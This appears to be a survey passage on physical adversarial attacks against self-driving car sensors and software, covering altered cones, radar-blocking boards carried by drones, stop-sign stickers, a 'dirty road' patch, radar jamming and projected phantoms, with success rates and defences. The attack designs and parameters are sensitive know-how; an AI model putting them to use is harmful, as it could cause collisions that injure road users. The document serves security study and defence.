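S′ is the altered shape, and t is a random rotation and shift. L is the sum of the camera model's and the LiDAR model's confidence that the object is there. R penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and any part that would lie below the road. The sum suits late fusion because no fusion rule can restore an object missing from both models' detection lists.

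LiDAR software makes this hard to solve with gradients because it usually sorts points into cells before the network processes them. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small change of shape has no effect until it moves a point across a boundary. Cao and colleagues replaced this jump with a steep but smooth curve. With ε at 2 centimetres, neither model then detected the altered cone in any of the 100 recorded scenes. Random dents of similar size succeeded in 8% of scenes, and a search without gradients succeeded in 9%.

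Each of these digital tests used a single frame with the object 7 metres ahead. A bench also deceived the models every time, and a child's toy car did so in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the models. Toy cars computed to deceive one pair of models deceived other pairs about 75% of the time.

The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues tested a full-size printed cube on a road, but only against LiDAR. The LiDAR model missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames but detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. After losing access to the vehicle, the team tested camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road. Both models missed an altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and an ordinary cone at only one.

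At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the car. Cao and colleagues give 7 metres as the braking distance from 40 km/h, so the miniature test covers only distances at which braking would come too late. They tested distances of 5 to 35 metres only on recorded data, where the attack's average success rate exceeded 95%. In a driving simulator, the cone caused a collision in every run.

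Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success to 66% of scenes, and retraining the camera model on altered benches reduced it to 69%. Cao and colleagues also suggested adding radar, but warned that changing an object's shape might also affect radar measurements.

### An object on the roof

Cao and colleagues left the colours alone because a strange pattern would make the object more conspicuous. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, changed both shape and colour. Their object sits on a vehicle's roof and hides the vehicle beneath it. They solved

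minimise over O: average of (H + λ₁F + λ₂R)

where O is the object's shape and colours. H grows with the detector's confidence in the real vehicle, F falls as its confidence in false vehicles elsewhere rises, and R again penalises roughness. They averaged over all the vehicles in a training set, so that one object would work on any of them.

The detector combined camera and LiDAR features. Tu and colleagues inserted the object into recordings from KITTI and XENITH, a larger North American collection. The table shows the share of vehicles for which the object hid the vehicle or created a false one.

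| What the object was computed to deceive | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random shape and colours) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LiDAR features only | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera features only | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

On XENITH, targeting LiDAR as well as the camera barely strengthened the attack. The attack therefore worked mainly by corrupting the camera features, much like the patches of Cheng and colleagues, so it is weaker evidence that an attack can deceive both sensors at once than its design suggests. A LiDAR-only detector was less vulnerable on XENITH, at 32.6%.

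Some of the false vehicles appeared far from the object. The detector assigns each LiDAR point the image features at the matching pixel. Things that are far apart on the road can be neighbours in the image, so an error of a few pixels can attach the object's features to a distant point. Retraining on attacked data and adding a network layer that suppresses noise cut the attack's overall success rate on XENITH from 49.8% to 10.8%. The success rate for hiding fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the rate for false vehicles fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%, because retraining doesn't correct the mismatch between pixels and points.

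Tu and colleagues did not test their attack physically. An object computed on one dataset succeeded on only 17% to 18% of vehicles in the other. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) lists a similar attack by Abdelfattah and colleagues, which also changes the shape and texture of a single object.

### Boards that hide a car from camera, LiDAR and radar

An object on a car's roof leaves most of the car's metal body exposed to radar. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested such an object on recorded scenes with simulated radar signals. The camera model detected the car in only 1% of scenes and the LiDAR model in 51%, but radar detected it in all of them, so a system that accepts a detection from any one sensor would have detected the car every time.

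One attack uses small flat boards that combine metal foil with a printed pattern. The foil blocks part of the car's radar echo and acts as a tilted mirror, reflecting the signal away from the receiver. It doesn't have to cover the whole car, because a few parts of the body produce much of the echo. The boards also add some LiDAR points and block others, and the printed pattern misleads the camera model. MetaWave and TileMask also used passive objects against radar, but did not combine them with a camera attack.

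To design the boards, Zhu and colleagues solved

minimise over N and P: M(x_C, x_L, x_R) + αN + βA

N is the number of boards, A their total area, and P their sizes, positions, angles and colours. M is the fused system's confidence that the car is there, given simulated camera, LiDAR and radar data x_C, x_L and x_R. The weights α and β favour fewer and smaller boards. For late fusion, M becomes the sum of the three separate confidences. Conventional radar software outputs no confidence, so they used

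1 / (1 + exp(f_T − f))

where f is the echo strength at the car's true distance and f_T is the detection threshold. The value is 0.5 when the echo just reaches the threshold and approaches zero as the echo weakens.

One object can deceive three sensors because they respond to different properties of it. Zhu and colleagues found that colour affected only the camera and that the boards' angle mattered mainly for radar. Position strongly affected all three sensors, so the method searches for positions first and then adjusts the other properties. The full method hid the car from every sensor in 94% of 100 recorded scenes, compared with 1% when positions were random and everything else was optimised.

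In the physical test, Zhu and colleagues drove a car with all three sensors towards a target car in two scenes, from 30 metres away to 5. Near the target, two drones each held a board, with a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre. Without the boards, LiDAR detected the target in 97% of 343 frames, the camera in 99% and radar in all of them. With the boards, LiDAR detected it in 4% of 351 frames, the camera in 7% and radar in none. All three sensors missed the car in 90% of these frames.

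The product of the three miss rates is 0.96 × 0.93 × 1.00, or 89%, close to the measured 90%. This is consistent with the boards being the shared cause and the remaining errors being roughly independent. It doesn't prove either, because with detection rates this low, any relationship between the errors would give a combined miss rate between 89% and 93%.

The few detections came at short range:

| Distance to the target | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | At least one sensor |
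|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 5 to 10 m | 9% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Zhu and colleagues argue that a tracker would dismiss these scattered detections as false alarms. At 32 km/h, the highest speed they tested, a car covers the last 5 metres of the test in about 0.6 seconds, during which a system that takes ten frames a second would detect the target only once or twice. When the team fed the perception results into Apollo's planning software, the planned path ended in a collision in both scenes.

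The radar result is the most surprising because an echo normally becomes about 1,300 times stronger as the distance shrinks from 30 metres to 5. The boards must therefore have removed nearly all of the car's reflection, unless stronger reflections from the surroundings also raised the detection threshold. Repeating the test with a different radar and a carmaker's own software would show how general the effect is.

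Zhu and colleagues also tested boards mounted on the target car and disguised as an advertisement and a roof sign. LiDAR detected the car in 6% of 138 frames, the camera in 1% and radar in none, so all three sensors missed it at once in at least 93% of them. Like TileMask, this version requires access to the car that the attacker wants to hide.

### Camera and radar without LiDAR

Many cars on sale have cameras and radar but no LiDAR. In the drone test, radar never detected the target and the camera missed it in 93% of frames, so the same software without LiDAR would have missed it in those frames. The attack might have worked better if the boards' positions had not also needed to deceive LiDAR.

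Zhu and colleagues computed separate boards for three camera-radar models, using recorded images and simulated radar. The attack reduced the share of targets found from 100% to 4% for CRFNet and to zero for LFusion and RRPN. The team also altered one sensor's data at a time to estimate how much each sensor contributed to the change in the models' confidence. The camera accounted for 77% of the change in CRFNet and 31% in LFusion, but only 1% in RRPN, which uses radar to choose the regions of the image it examines.

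RRPN is thus the opposite of the detectors that Zhou and colleagues tested, in which the camera proposed objects and radar errors did little harm. An attacker who knows which sensor proposes objects may need to deceive only that one. In a late-fusion method that combined all three sensors, their shares were much more even, at 28% to 37%, so an attacker has more reason to deceive them all.

Apart from this work, there is little evidence on joint attacks against cameras and radar. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no coordinated attacks on both sensors. Zhou and colleagues tested both in October 2026, but only separately.

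Khan and colleagues write in *SoK* that coordinated attacks are generally scarce partly because the experiments are difficult. Researchers need synchronised equipment, simulators that model several sensors consistently, and access to fusion software that carmakers rarely share. The scarcity is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are impractical.

### False signals that support each other

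Khan and colleagues also proposed an appearing attack that pairs an infrared projection with false LiDAR points. To simulate it, they copied pictures of pedestrians into recorded KITTI images and added a matching cluster of points at the same location in the LiDAR data. In the published example, the model detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car in the scene with a confidence of 0.43.

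The paper gives no success rate, and it is unclear how much the example reveals about fusion. It calls the model, PointPillars, a fusion model but elsewhere lists it among detectors that process only LiDAR data. If the example used the LiDAR-only version, the false points deceived it without any help from the picture. Running the model with only the picture, and then with only the points, would settle this.

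The simulation also leaves out how the attacker would deliver the signals. Khan and colleagues expect the attacker to need a clear view of the car from 10 to 100 metres away and a rough idea of where its camera and LiDAR are relative to each other. The two signals would have to be synchronised to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 14 to 69 centimetres. The projection would also face the same obstacles as other infrared attacks, such as filters and sunlight.

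### What coordination costs the attacker

When an attacker uses a separate device for each sensor, the chances of success multiply, which is what normally protects the car. If three devices each succeed independently in 80% of frames, all three succeed together in only 51%. Zhu and colleagues considered combining existing camera, LiDAR and radar attacks and judged it nearly impossible to keep them synchronised for long enough.

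How closely a camera ghost and a radar ghost must align depends partly on the car's checks. The distance check described earlier allowed a difference of up to 10.5 metres, so the two ghosts would not have to coincide exactly.

Attackers also need detailed knowledge of the system. An object hidden from every sensor goes undetected whatever the fusion rule, but the attacker must know each detector well enough to design the object. All three teams that designed physical objects assumed white-box access. Zhu and colleagues also assumed the attacker could choose the road, the weather and the target car, and prepare the boards for that scene in advance.

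These costs are a good reason to combine sensors, since most known attacks affect only one. The rooftop object, for example, deceived the camera almost completely but never hid the car from radar.

A single passive object avoids many of these difficulties and moves most of the work from the attack itself to the preparation. It needs no transmitter or synchronisation, because every sensor measures the same object in the same place. Its placement also doesn't have to be exact. The boards still hid the car in about 90% of frames when they were 15 centimetres out of position and turned 12 degrees too far, while the drones' average errors were only 10 centimetres and 5 degrees.

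This advantage applies mainly to attacks that hide objects. A passive object that looks like a car to every sensor has to stand where the car appears to be, and braking for a real obstacle is not a perception error. To make a vehicle brake on an empty road, an attacker still has to coordinate false signals across sensors, so sensor fusion should protect better against detecting nonexistent objects than against missing hidden ones.

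Retraining reduced the boards' success on recorded scenes from 94% to 50%. Another defence could use the LiDAR points that the detector fails to recognise. The boards are small compared with the back of a car, so most laser pulses aimed at the car should still reach it. Software that slows the vehicle for any dense cluster of points in its path, whatever the label, might therefore counter the attack, though it would also slow the vehicle for spray or exhaust fumes. A vehicle with only cameras and radar has less usable data for such a defence, because the boards weaken the radar echo.

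## Simulations of the whole driving system

A car whose sensors all miss an obstacle will hit it only if the error lasts until the car has too little room to brake. Researchers can test this in closed-loop simulations, where the driving software controls a simulated car and reacts to the error. They can't test it with recorded data, because the recorded car's movements are fixed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, the recorded car didn't speed up when the car ahead seemed farther away.

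### What happens after a detection error

Tracking filters out short detection errors because a typical tracker starts a track only after an object has appeared in several frames in a row, and deletes it only after several misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares settings from three trackers. Apollo's tracker deletes a track after 6 misses, while one from a research paper does so after 40.

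If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that six given frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or 5%. At 98%, the chance is 89% for six frames and 45% for forty. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes long runs of misses more likely than in this calculation.

Prediction can enlarge an error that tracking does not remove. If a detected car seems to drift sideways by 50 centimetres in half a second, its apparent sideways speed is 1 metre per second. If the prediction assumes that speed stays constant, the car's predicted position three seconds ahead is 3 metres off, almost a full lane.

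Changing an object's label can also cause a tracking error. In an experiment on nuScenes recordings, Zhang, Luo and colleagues' *SoK* switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the relabeled car as a new object and discarded its original track. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the car's predicted path disappeared.

Complete driving systems often contain safeguards that research prototypes lack. According to *SoK*, Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement and may skip prediction for slow objects. Earlier attacks targeted a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

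Planning reacts mainly to what is close and in the car's path. A car at 50 km/h that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop, so it can continue for another six seconds before it has to brake hard for a ghost target 100 metres ahead. A misread sign matters only if obeying it would change the car's behaviour.

### Error-propagation graphs

Zhang, Luo and colleagues draw these dependencies as graphs. Each graph starts with a physical attack, passes through errors in the software and ends with a physical result such as a collision. An arrow from one error to the next applies only under stated conditions, including the following:

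- Precision is low if the attacker can't control the error, medium if the error is targeted but uncertain, and high if control is reliable.
- Continuity is low if the error lasts one frame, medium if it affects several frames inconsistently, and high if it occurs in every frame.
- Distance describes whether the error is close enough to require an immediate response, likely to matter soon, or too far away to matter.

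Here are simplified versions of two of the graphs, one for a camera patch that shifts an object's detected position and one for a radar signal that hides an object:

```
Camera: patch → shifted box → hijacked track → wrong predicted path
        → planning error → braking or collision
Radar:  false signal → missed object → planning error → collision
```

The camera attack needs high precision because the box has to move in a chosen direction. Medium continuity is enough because the tracker fills the gaps. Under the survey's rules, however, its precision can be at most medium, since the attacker can't control real-world factors such as changing light.

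The radar attack gets no help from a tracker and must hide the object in every frame at close range. MadRadar, one of the attacks behind this graph, usually failed to hide objects within about 25 metres. A car that detects a stationary obstacle at 25 metres can still stop if it is travelling at 50 km/h, but not at 80 km/h, when it needs about 41 metres. The graph's broad distance categories don't capture this difference.

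Both graphs also assume that the car relies on the attacked sensor alone. Researchers had tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on detection or localisation with sensor fusion.

Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their differences. Fifteen specialists later reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty.

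### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang and colleagues measured how often stop-sign attacks made a simulated car run the sign. They reproduced the RP2 and FTE attacks and obtained SIB's patterns from its creators. They filmed the printed signs from 45 to 4 metres away on a real road and recorded how often each detector missed them at each distance. In the simulator, they randomly removed stop-sign detections at the same rates. The rest of the driving system included a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

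The most successful attack had an average success rate of 71.2% of frames, yet the car ran no stop signs in any test at 40, 48 or 56 km/h. The detection rates for that attack, RP2 against YOLOv2, help explain why:

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
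| 20 to 25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25 to 45 m | 0% | 0% |

The average covers nine distance ranges, five of them beyond 20 metres, where the detector also missed the unaltered sign. The same calculation gives an unaltered sign a "success rate" of 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack reduced detection most within 5 metres, where it was too late to affect the stop.

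SIB failed for a similar reason. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames from 15 to 20 metres away. The tracker had therefore established a track of the sign before the car had to brake.

### Adding speed and braking distance to the attack

Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, which computes the attacks differently. Earlier attacks averaged over many sign sizes in the image and gave each size equal weight. However, a car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small. The probability that the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², and SysAdv weights the sizes accordingly. For example, a sign that is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres is 60 pixels wide at 20 metres and 120 at 10. The car takes twice as long to go from 40 to 20 metres as from 20 to 10, but the sign's width grows by only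 30 pixels instead of 60. The car therefore records four times as many frames per pixel of width in the first stretch.

The second change reduces the number of sizes the pattern has to cover. SysAdv leaves out the sizes for distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector rarely finds even a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs with a violation, original | Runs with a violation, SysAdv |
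|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 40 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40 km/h | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 48 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 40 km/h | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 48 km/h | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 56 km/h | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten runs, and the 10% result also required an extra smoothing term. On average, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The weighting alone raised it by 20 points and the limited range alone by 28. FTE worked better at higher speeds because a faster car must detect the sign from farther away, where the pattern is more effective.

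The original attacks caused violations under some settings. When FTE was used against YOLOv5 on a car that drove at 56 km/h and braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, the car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of an older Autoware version. When it braked at 6 metres per second squared, it always stopped. An existing attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The finding that detector attacks cause no violations therefore applies to particular stop-sign attacks on a car that brakes hard.

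### The Dirty Road Patch

Attacking lane-keeping is a different problem because the car's own steering changes what the camera records next. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a large road patch that looks like dirt and makes OpenPilot steer out of its lane. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 72 km/h a successful attack on one camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

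The effect grows quickly if the steering keeps turning the same way. For small changes of direction, the sideways movement is roughly

y = v²kt³/6

where v is the car's speed, t the time and k the rate at which its path becomes more curved. With v = 20 metres per second and k = 0.011 per metre per second, the car moves 9 centimetres in half a second and 73 centimetres in a full second. The patch therefore has to keep working as the car turns.

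The team computed such a patch using a recording of an ordinary drive. After each frame, a simple model of the car's movement calculated where the false steering would take the car, and software shifted and rotated the next recorded image to match. The optimisation changed the patch to bend the path that OpenPilot planned between the detected lane lines.

The team attacked each of 40 recorded ten-second drives twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the assumed reaction time of a driver. To leave its lane, the car had to move sideways 0.735 metres on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a local road. At least 97.5% of the 80 attacks succeeded, after 0.9 seconds on average. With patches 12 metres long, the method succeeded in 66% of cases, whereas a version computed without accounting for the car's movement never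 succeeded.

These tests combined recorded images with a simple movement model. The team also ran OpenPilot in LGSVL, a 3D driving simulator, with one motorway scene and one local-road scene. Each scene had 18 starting positions, and the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry in every run.

The simulator had no automatic emergency braking, so Sato and colleagues added a test with a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 45 km/h. They fed false lane positions from the simulation into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten runs without the attack. The collision warning sounded in five of the attacked runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the team never saw the emergency brakes engage. Cardboard reflects radar less strongly than a vehicle does, so the brakes might have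 engaged for a real vehicle.

The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the lane-keeping software. When Sato and colleagues used patches computed for one OpenPilot lane model against another, the average success rate was 63%. They did not test another carmaker's system.

### Camera disturbances in CARLA

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues attacked the camera images of two learned driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both agents also use LiDAR, but the attacks did not alter the LiDAR data. One attack blurred the images, as sound can do to a stabilised camera. Another added the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference causes. A third made small pixel changes designed to produce ghost objects.

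The simulator's driving score is

driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1 and is multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits three vehicles scores 100 × 0.6³, or 21.6.

| Disturbance | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
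| Blur | Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Strong interference | Every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Strong interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |
| Ghost objects, smaller pixel changes | Every frame | 23.4 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, smaller pixel changes | Every 4th | 1.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, smaller pixel changes | Every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |

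Continuous blur caused the reported drop of up to 99%. Under this blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights while covering 65% of the route, even though its LiDAR was intact. Strong interference in every frame gave it almost the same score because the car got stuck after about 3 metres, without a recorded violation. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates such cases by also counting how often a car stops moving, leaves the road or departs from its route.

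The results for weaker disturbances are hard to rank. Interference in every fourth frame left Transfuser's score at 100, while less frequent interference cut it to 21.6. Interfuser sometimes did better under attack than without one, partly because its cautious safety controller had made it run out of time in the normal run. The table gives one score per setting, from a single 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. CARLA runs vary by chance, and one additional collision with a vehicle lowers a score by 40%.

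*ReasonBreak* (2026) reduces this problem by subtracting the deviation in an unattacked run from the deviation under attack. It counts the attack as successful only if the average difference exceeds a threshold over several consecutive steps. Repeating each drive many times, with and without the attack, would also show how much of a low score is due to chance.

### Why the results differ

The stop-sign car had a separate tracker, which kept the sign on its list through short gaps in detection. Transfuser has no such list and converts camera and LiDAR features directly into a path. This may make it more sensitive to brief disturbances, but the tests did not isolate this cause. Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude learned systems like Transfuser from their graphs, so their rules about tracking don't explain the *AD²* results.

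The disturbances also differed in strength. A patterned stop sign changes a small part of the image, while heavy blur affects lanes, traffic lights and vehicles all at once. The road patch falls between the two, but it covers the part that lane-keeping depends on most.

The attackers also had different kinds of access. Sato and colleagues knew the lane model and had a recording of the target road. Sahu and colleagues assumed no knowledge of the driving agent, but their software could alter the camera images directly at chosen intervals.

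The methods that worked against modular systems, SysAdv and the Dirty Road Patch, both accounted for the car's movement when computing the pattern. A carmaker that tests only older patterns could therefore underestimate the risk.

### Light, radio and hardware in simulators

A simulator usually gives the driving software a finished image. Many light attacks depend on camera effects such as infrared sensitivity, row-by-row exposure and the merging of several exposures, which the image lacks unless researchers add them. Sahu and colleagues added blur and coloured strips directly to the image, so their tests start after the hardest part of the physical attack has succeeded.

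Radar simulation has a similar gap because many driving simulators calculate radar points from object positions, without simulating chirps, phase or echoes that bounce off several surfaces. Researchers can insert a ghost target as a point, but the simulation can't show whether a transmitter could have created it. None of the closed-loop experiments above attacked radar.

Wang and colleagues made camera simulations more realistic by using detection rates measured on a real road. However, they filmed with a phone in sunny weather, and they removed detections at random, which probably produces fewer long gaps in detection than real misses would.

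Simulated timing can also be too favourable to the driving agent. In the *AD²* tests, CARLA paused until the agent had responded before moving the scene forward. On a road, a car going 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres during a 100-millisecond delay.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, argue that simulations can't capture the full complexity of real deployment. They tested attacks on small physical cars, where false lane lines from a projector reached a real camera and changed the steering. Computing an iterative gradient attack on the car's own processor also lowered the frame rate, and a simulator that waits for the software would hide this slowdown. The cars had a single camera, and because they drove at only 1 to 2 metres per second, the tests didn't reproduce the speeds and braking distances of road traffic.

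## Tests on production vehicles

A test on a production car uses the maker's own cameras, detectors, trackers and rules for when to act, which simulators and small model cars can only imitate. Researchers can seldom inspect the software, so they have to infer which part failed from a symbol on the dashboard or from the car's braking or steering. They also have few cars and little time with each, and a result usually comes from a few passes with one software version.

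### Jamming a Tesla's radar in 2016

Yan, Xu and Liu reported attacks on the radar of a Tesla Model S in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, presented at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2016. They parked the car 2 to 3 metres from a cart carrying their transmitter. The radar detected the cart, and the dashboard showed it as a vehicle ahead. When the team switched on interference in the radar's frequency band, the displayed vehicle disappeared at once. It reappeared when they switched the interference off. They repeated this many times, with Autopilot (Tesla's driver-assistance system) on and off, and always got the same result.

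Spoofing was much less precise. The radar was active only a small part of the time, so the team could not reliably place a false signal at the right moment. They adjusted the signal back and forth until the distance of the displayed vehicle began to change periodically, but did not show that they could put a ghost target at a chosen distance.

Neither the car nor the cart moved during the radar tests, so the results don't show how the car would have driven. The tests were at short range, but a jammer on the vehicle ahead might also work from farther away, because the radar's echo weakens faster with distance than the jammer's signal does. By the formula for a transmitter beside a reflecting object, a signal as powerful as the radar's own would be about 8 times as strong as the echo at 2.5 metres and about 3,100 times as strong at 50 metres, for an object with a radar cross-section of 10 square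 metres. A roadside jammer, however, would soon leave the radar's field of view.

The team tested a camera only on a bench. A bright lamp aimed at it hid the whole image, and a laser blinded it for about 3 seconds. Holding the laser within half a metre for a few seconds permanently damaged the sensor. An infrared lamp had no effect, which Yan and colleagues attributed to the camera's filter. The car hit obstacles when the team jammed its ultrasonic parking sensors, which are separate from the camera and radar.

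Tesla replied that it had not been able to reproduce any real-world case that put its drivers at risk, according to Sophos' *Tesla Model S's Autopilot can be blinded with off-the-shelf hardware* (2016). Wenyuan Xu, one of the researchers, said that in the worst case, jamming would cause a self-driving car that relies on its radar to miss an obstacle. The experiment made this scenario more credible by making a detected object vanish, but it did not test whether a self-driving car would miss an obstacle as a result.

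### Stickers, tape and projections

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Stickers on the road surface caused the car to steer into the lane for oncoming traffic.

According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the researchers at first found the car's lane recognition robust, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly hidden lines. But three small stickers were enough to mislead it. The two findings are consistent, because software that completes a worn line from a few fragments may also mistake a few stray marks for a line. This would make it harder to hide a real lane from the car than to make it detect a false one.

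The lab had also broken into the Autopilot computer, so it could compare camera images with the lanes the software detected in them. Someone without this access would not have had that help in designing the stickers, although anyone could place the finished ones. The lab published a video demonstration but no success rate over repeated drives.

Tesla answered that drivers can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. That protection depends on how quickly the car leaves its lane. In Sato and colleagues' road-patch tests of OpenPilot, a different system, the car usually left its lane before a driver could be expected to react. Tesla had a stronger argument against the lab's other camera attack, which switched on the automatic wipers by showing an image on a television directly in front of the windscreen. The company said that drivers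 would never face this situation and that it posed no safety problem.

In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, which lengthened the middle bar of the "3", caused the Mobileye camera system in two 2016 Teslas to read the limit as 85. When a driver set the cruise control to adopt the detected limit, the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked before it reached 85 mph. Mobileye and Tesla took an interest in the findings but announced no plans to change the existing systems. A newer Mobileye camera did not make the same mistake in McAfee's limited tests.

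In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues fooled vehicle cameras with images made of light, which they called phantoms. They projected a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, and the car braked. They also inserted a road sign into a video advertisement. Showing the sign for less than half a second was enough to fool the Tesla, and about an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye 630, a camera system that owners add to an existing car. Gupta and Passerone warn that phantoms showing false speed limits could make a car drive too fast.

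The Model X also had radar, which would not have detected a pedestrian in the projected light. The car presumably braked on the camera's detection alone. Braking when only one sensor detects an obstacle gives the best protection against attacks that hide real objects, but the worst against attacks that make false ones appear. As a defence, Nassi and colleagues proposed checking a detected object's brightness, surface, surroundings and apparent depth. They reported that Mobileye did not consider it a flaw for the system to recognise a picture of a sign as a sign.

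Carmakers have since replaced most of these systems in new cars. Tesla stopped fitting Mobileye systems in 2016, began leaving radar out of new cars in 2021, and has now ended production of the Model S. It replaced hardware 2.5 with a new computer in 2019, and has since replaced that computer too. Mobileye has also replaced the chip that McAfee tested. Many of the older cars are still on the road, but these four tests cannot show how a car sold today would react.

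### Thirty combinations on four recent cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), some of whom had simulated stop-sign attacks in 2023, ran the broadest test on recent cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* examines whether stickers that hide a sign from research models also hide it from cars on sale. Only two earlier papers on such patches and posters reported tests on a production vehicle, each with one vehicle model and one run per attack.

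The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, it said only that the cars were among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognised stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limits, and car 2 recognised both, giving five combinations of car and sign type.

The researchers tried RP2, SIB and FTE on each of the five pairings. These were the three sticker and poster methods that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. The researchers computed each pattern once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, as surrogates for the cars' unknown software, which made 30 combinations in total. None of the methods had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors and checked them on research models first.

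The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The driver started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to recognise it, and passed it at 5 mph (8 km/h), the site's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed it, but the cars displayed a new speed limit only as they drove past the sign. The driver made three passes for each combination. The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every pass.

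| Attack | Frames in which the rebuilt attack worked on a research model | Original paper's success rate on other models | Successful combinations on the four cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed on all three passes. In the other two, it succeeded on all three, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two rates measure different things because the papers tested research models and mostly counted frames, whereas each trial here was a whole pass. The order of the methods is still informative, since FTE had by far the best record on research models but never worked on any of the four cars. Its inventors had reported deceiving an unnamed car, which may or may not have been one of those four models.

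Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from car 2. One used RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used SIB computed on YOLOv5. Both methods failed on the same car when each was computed on the other model, and neither hid a speed-limit sign from it. Wang and colleagues could not explain this pattern without access to the car's software. They suggest that the maker may have tuned the detector to avoid false stop signs, which would make real ones easier to suppress, or may still be using an older model design.

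Three passes are enough to separate attacks that nearly always work from attacks that nearly always fail. They say little about anything in between. An attack that works on one pass in five would fail three times in a row in

0.8³ = 51%

of such tests, so some of the 28 failures could hide an attack that occasionally works. One missed stop sign in five would still be dangerous. Conversely, an attack that works on only half of all passes would succeed three times running in one test out of eight. The team kept the number low because the 14 signs already took more than two hours per car, and over a longer session the changing sunlight would have affected the comparison.

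The result may also apply to fewer other cars than the paper estimates. Wang and colleagues write that their findings can represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes all sales by five possible brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. If Toyota was the brand they left out, the share falls to about 19%, and it falls further if a brand uses different cameras or software in its other models.

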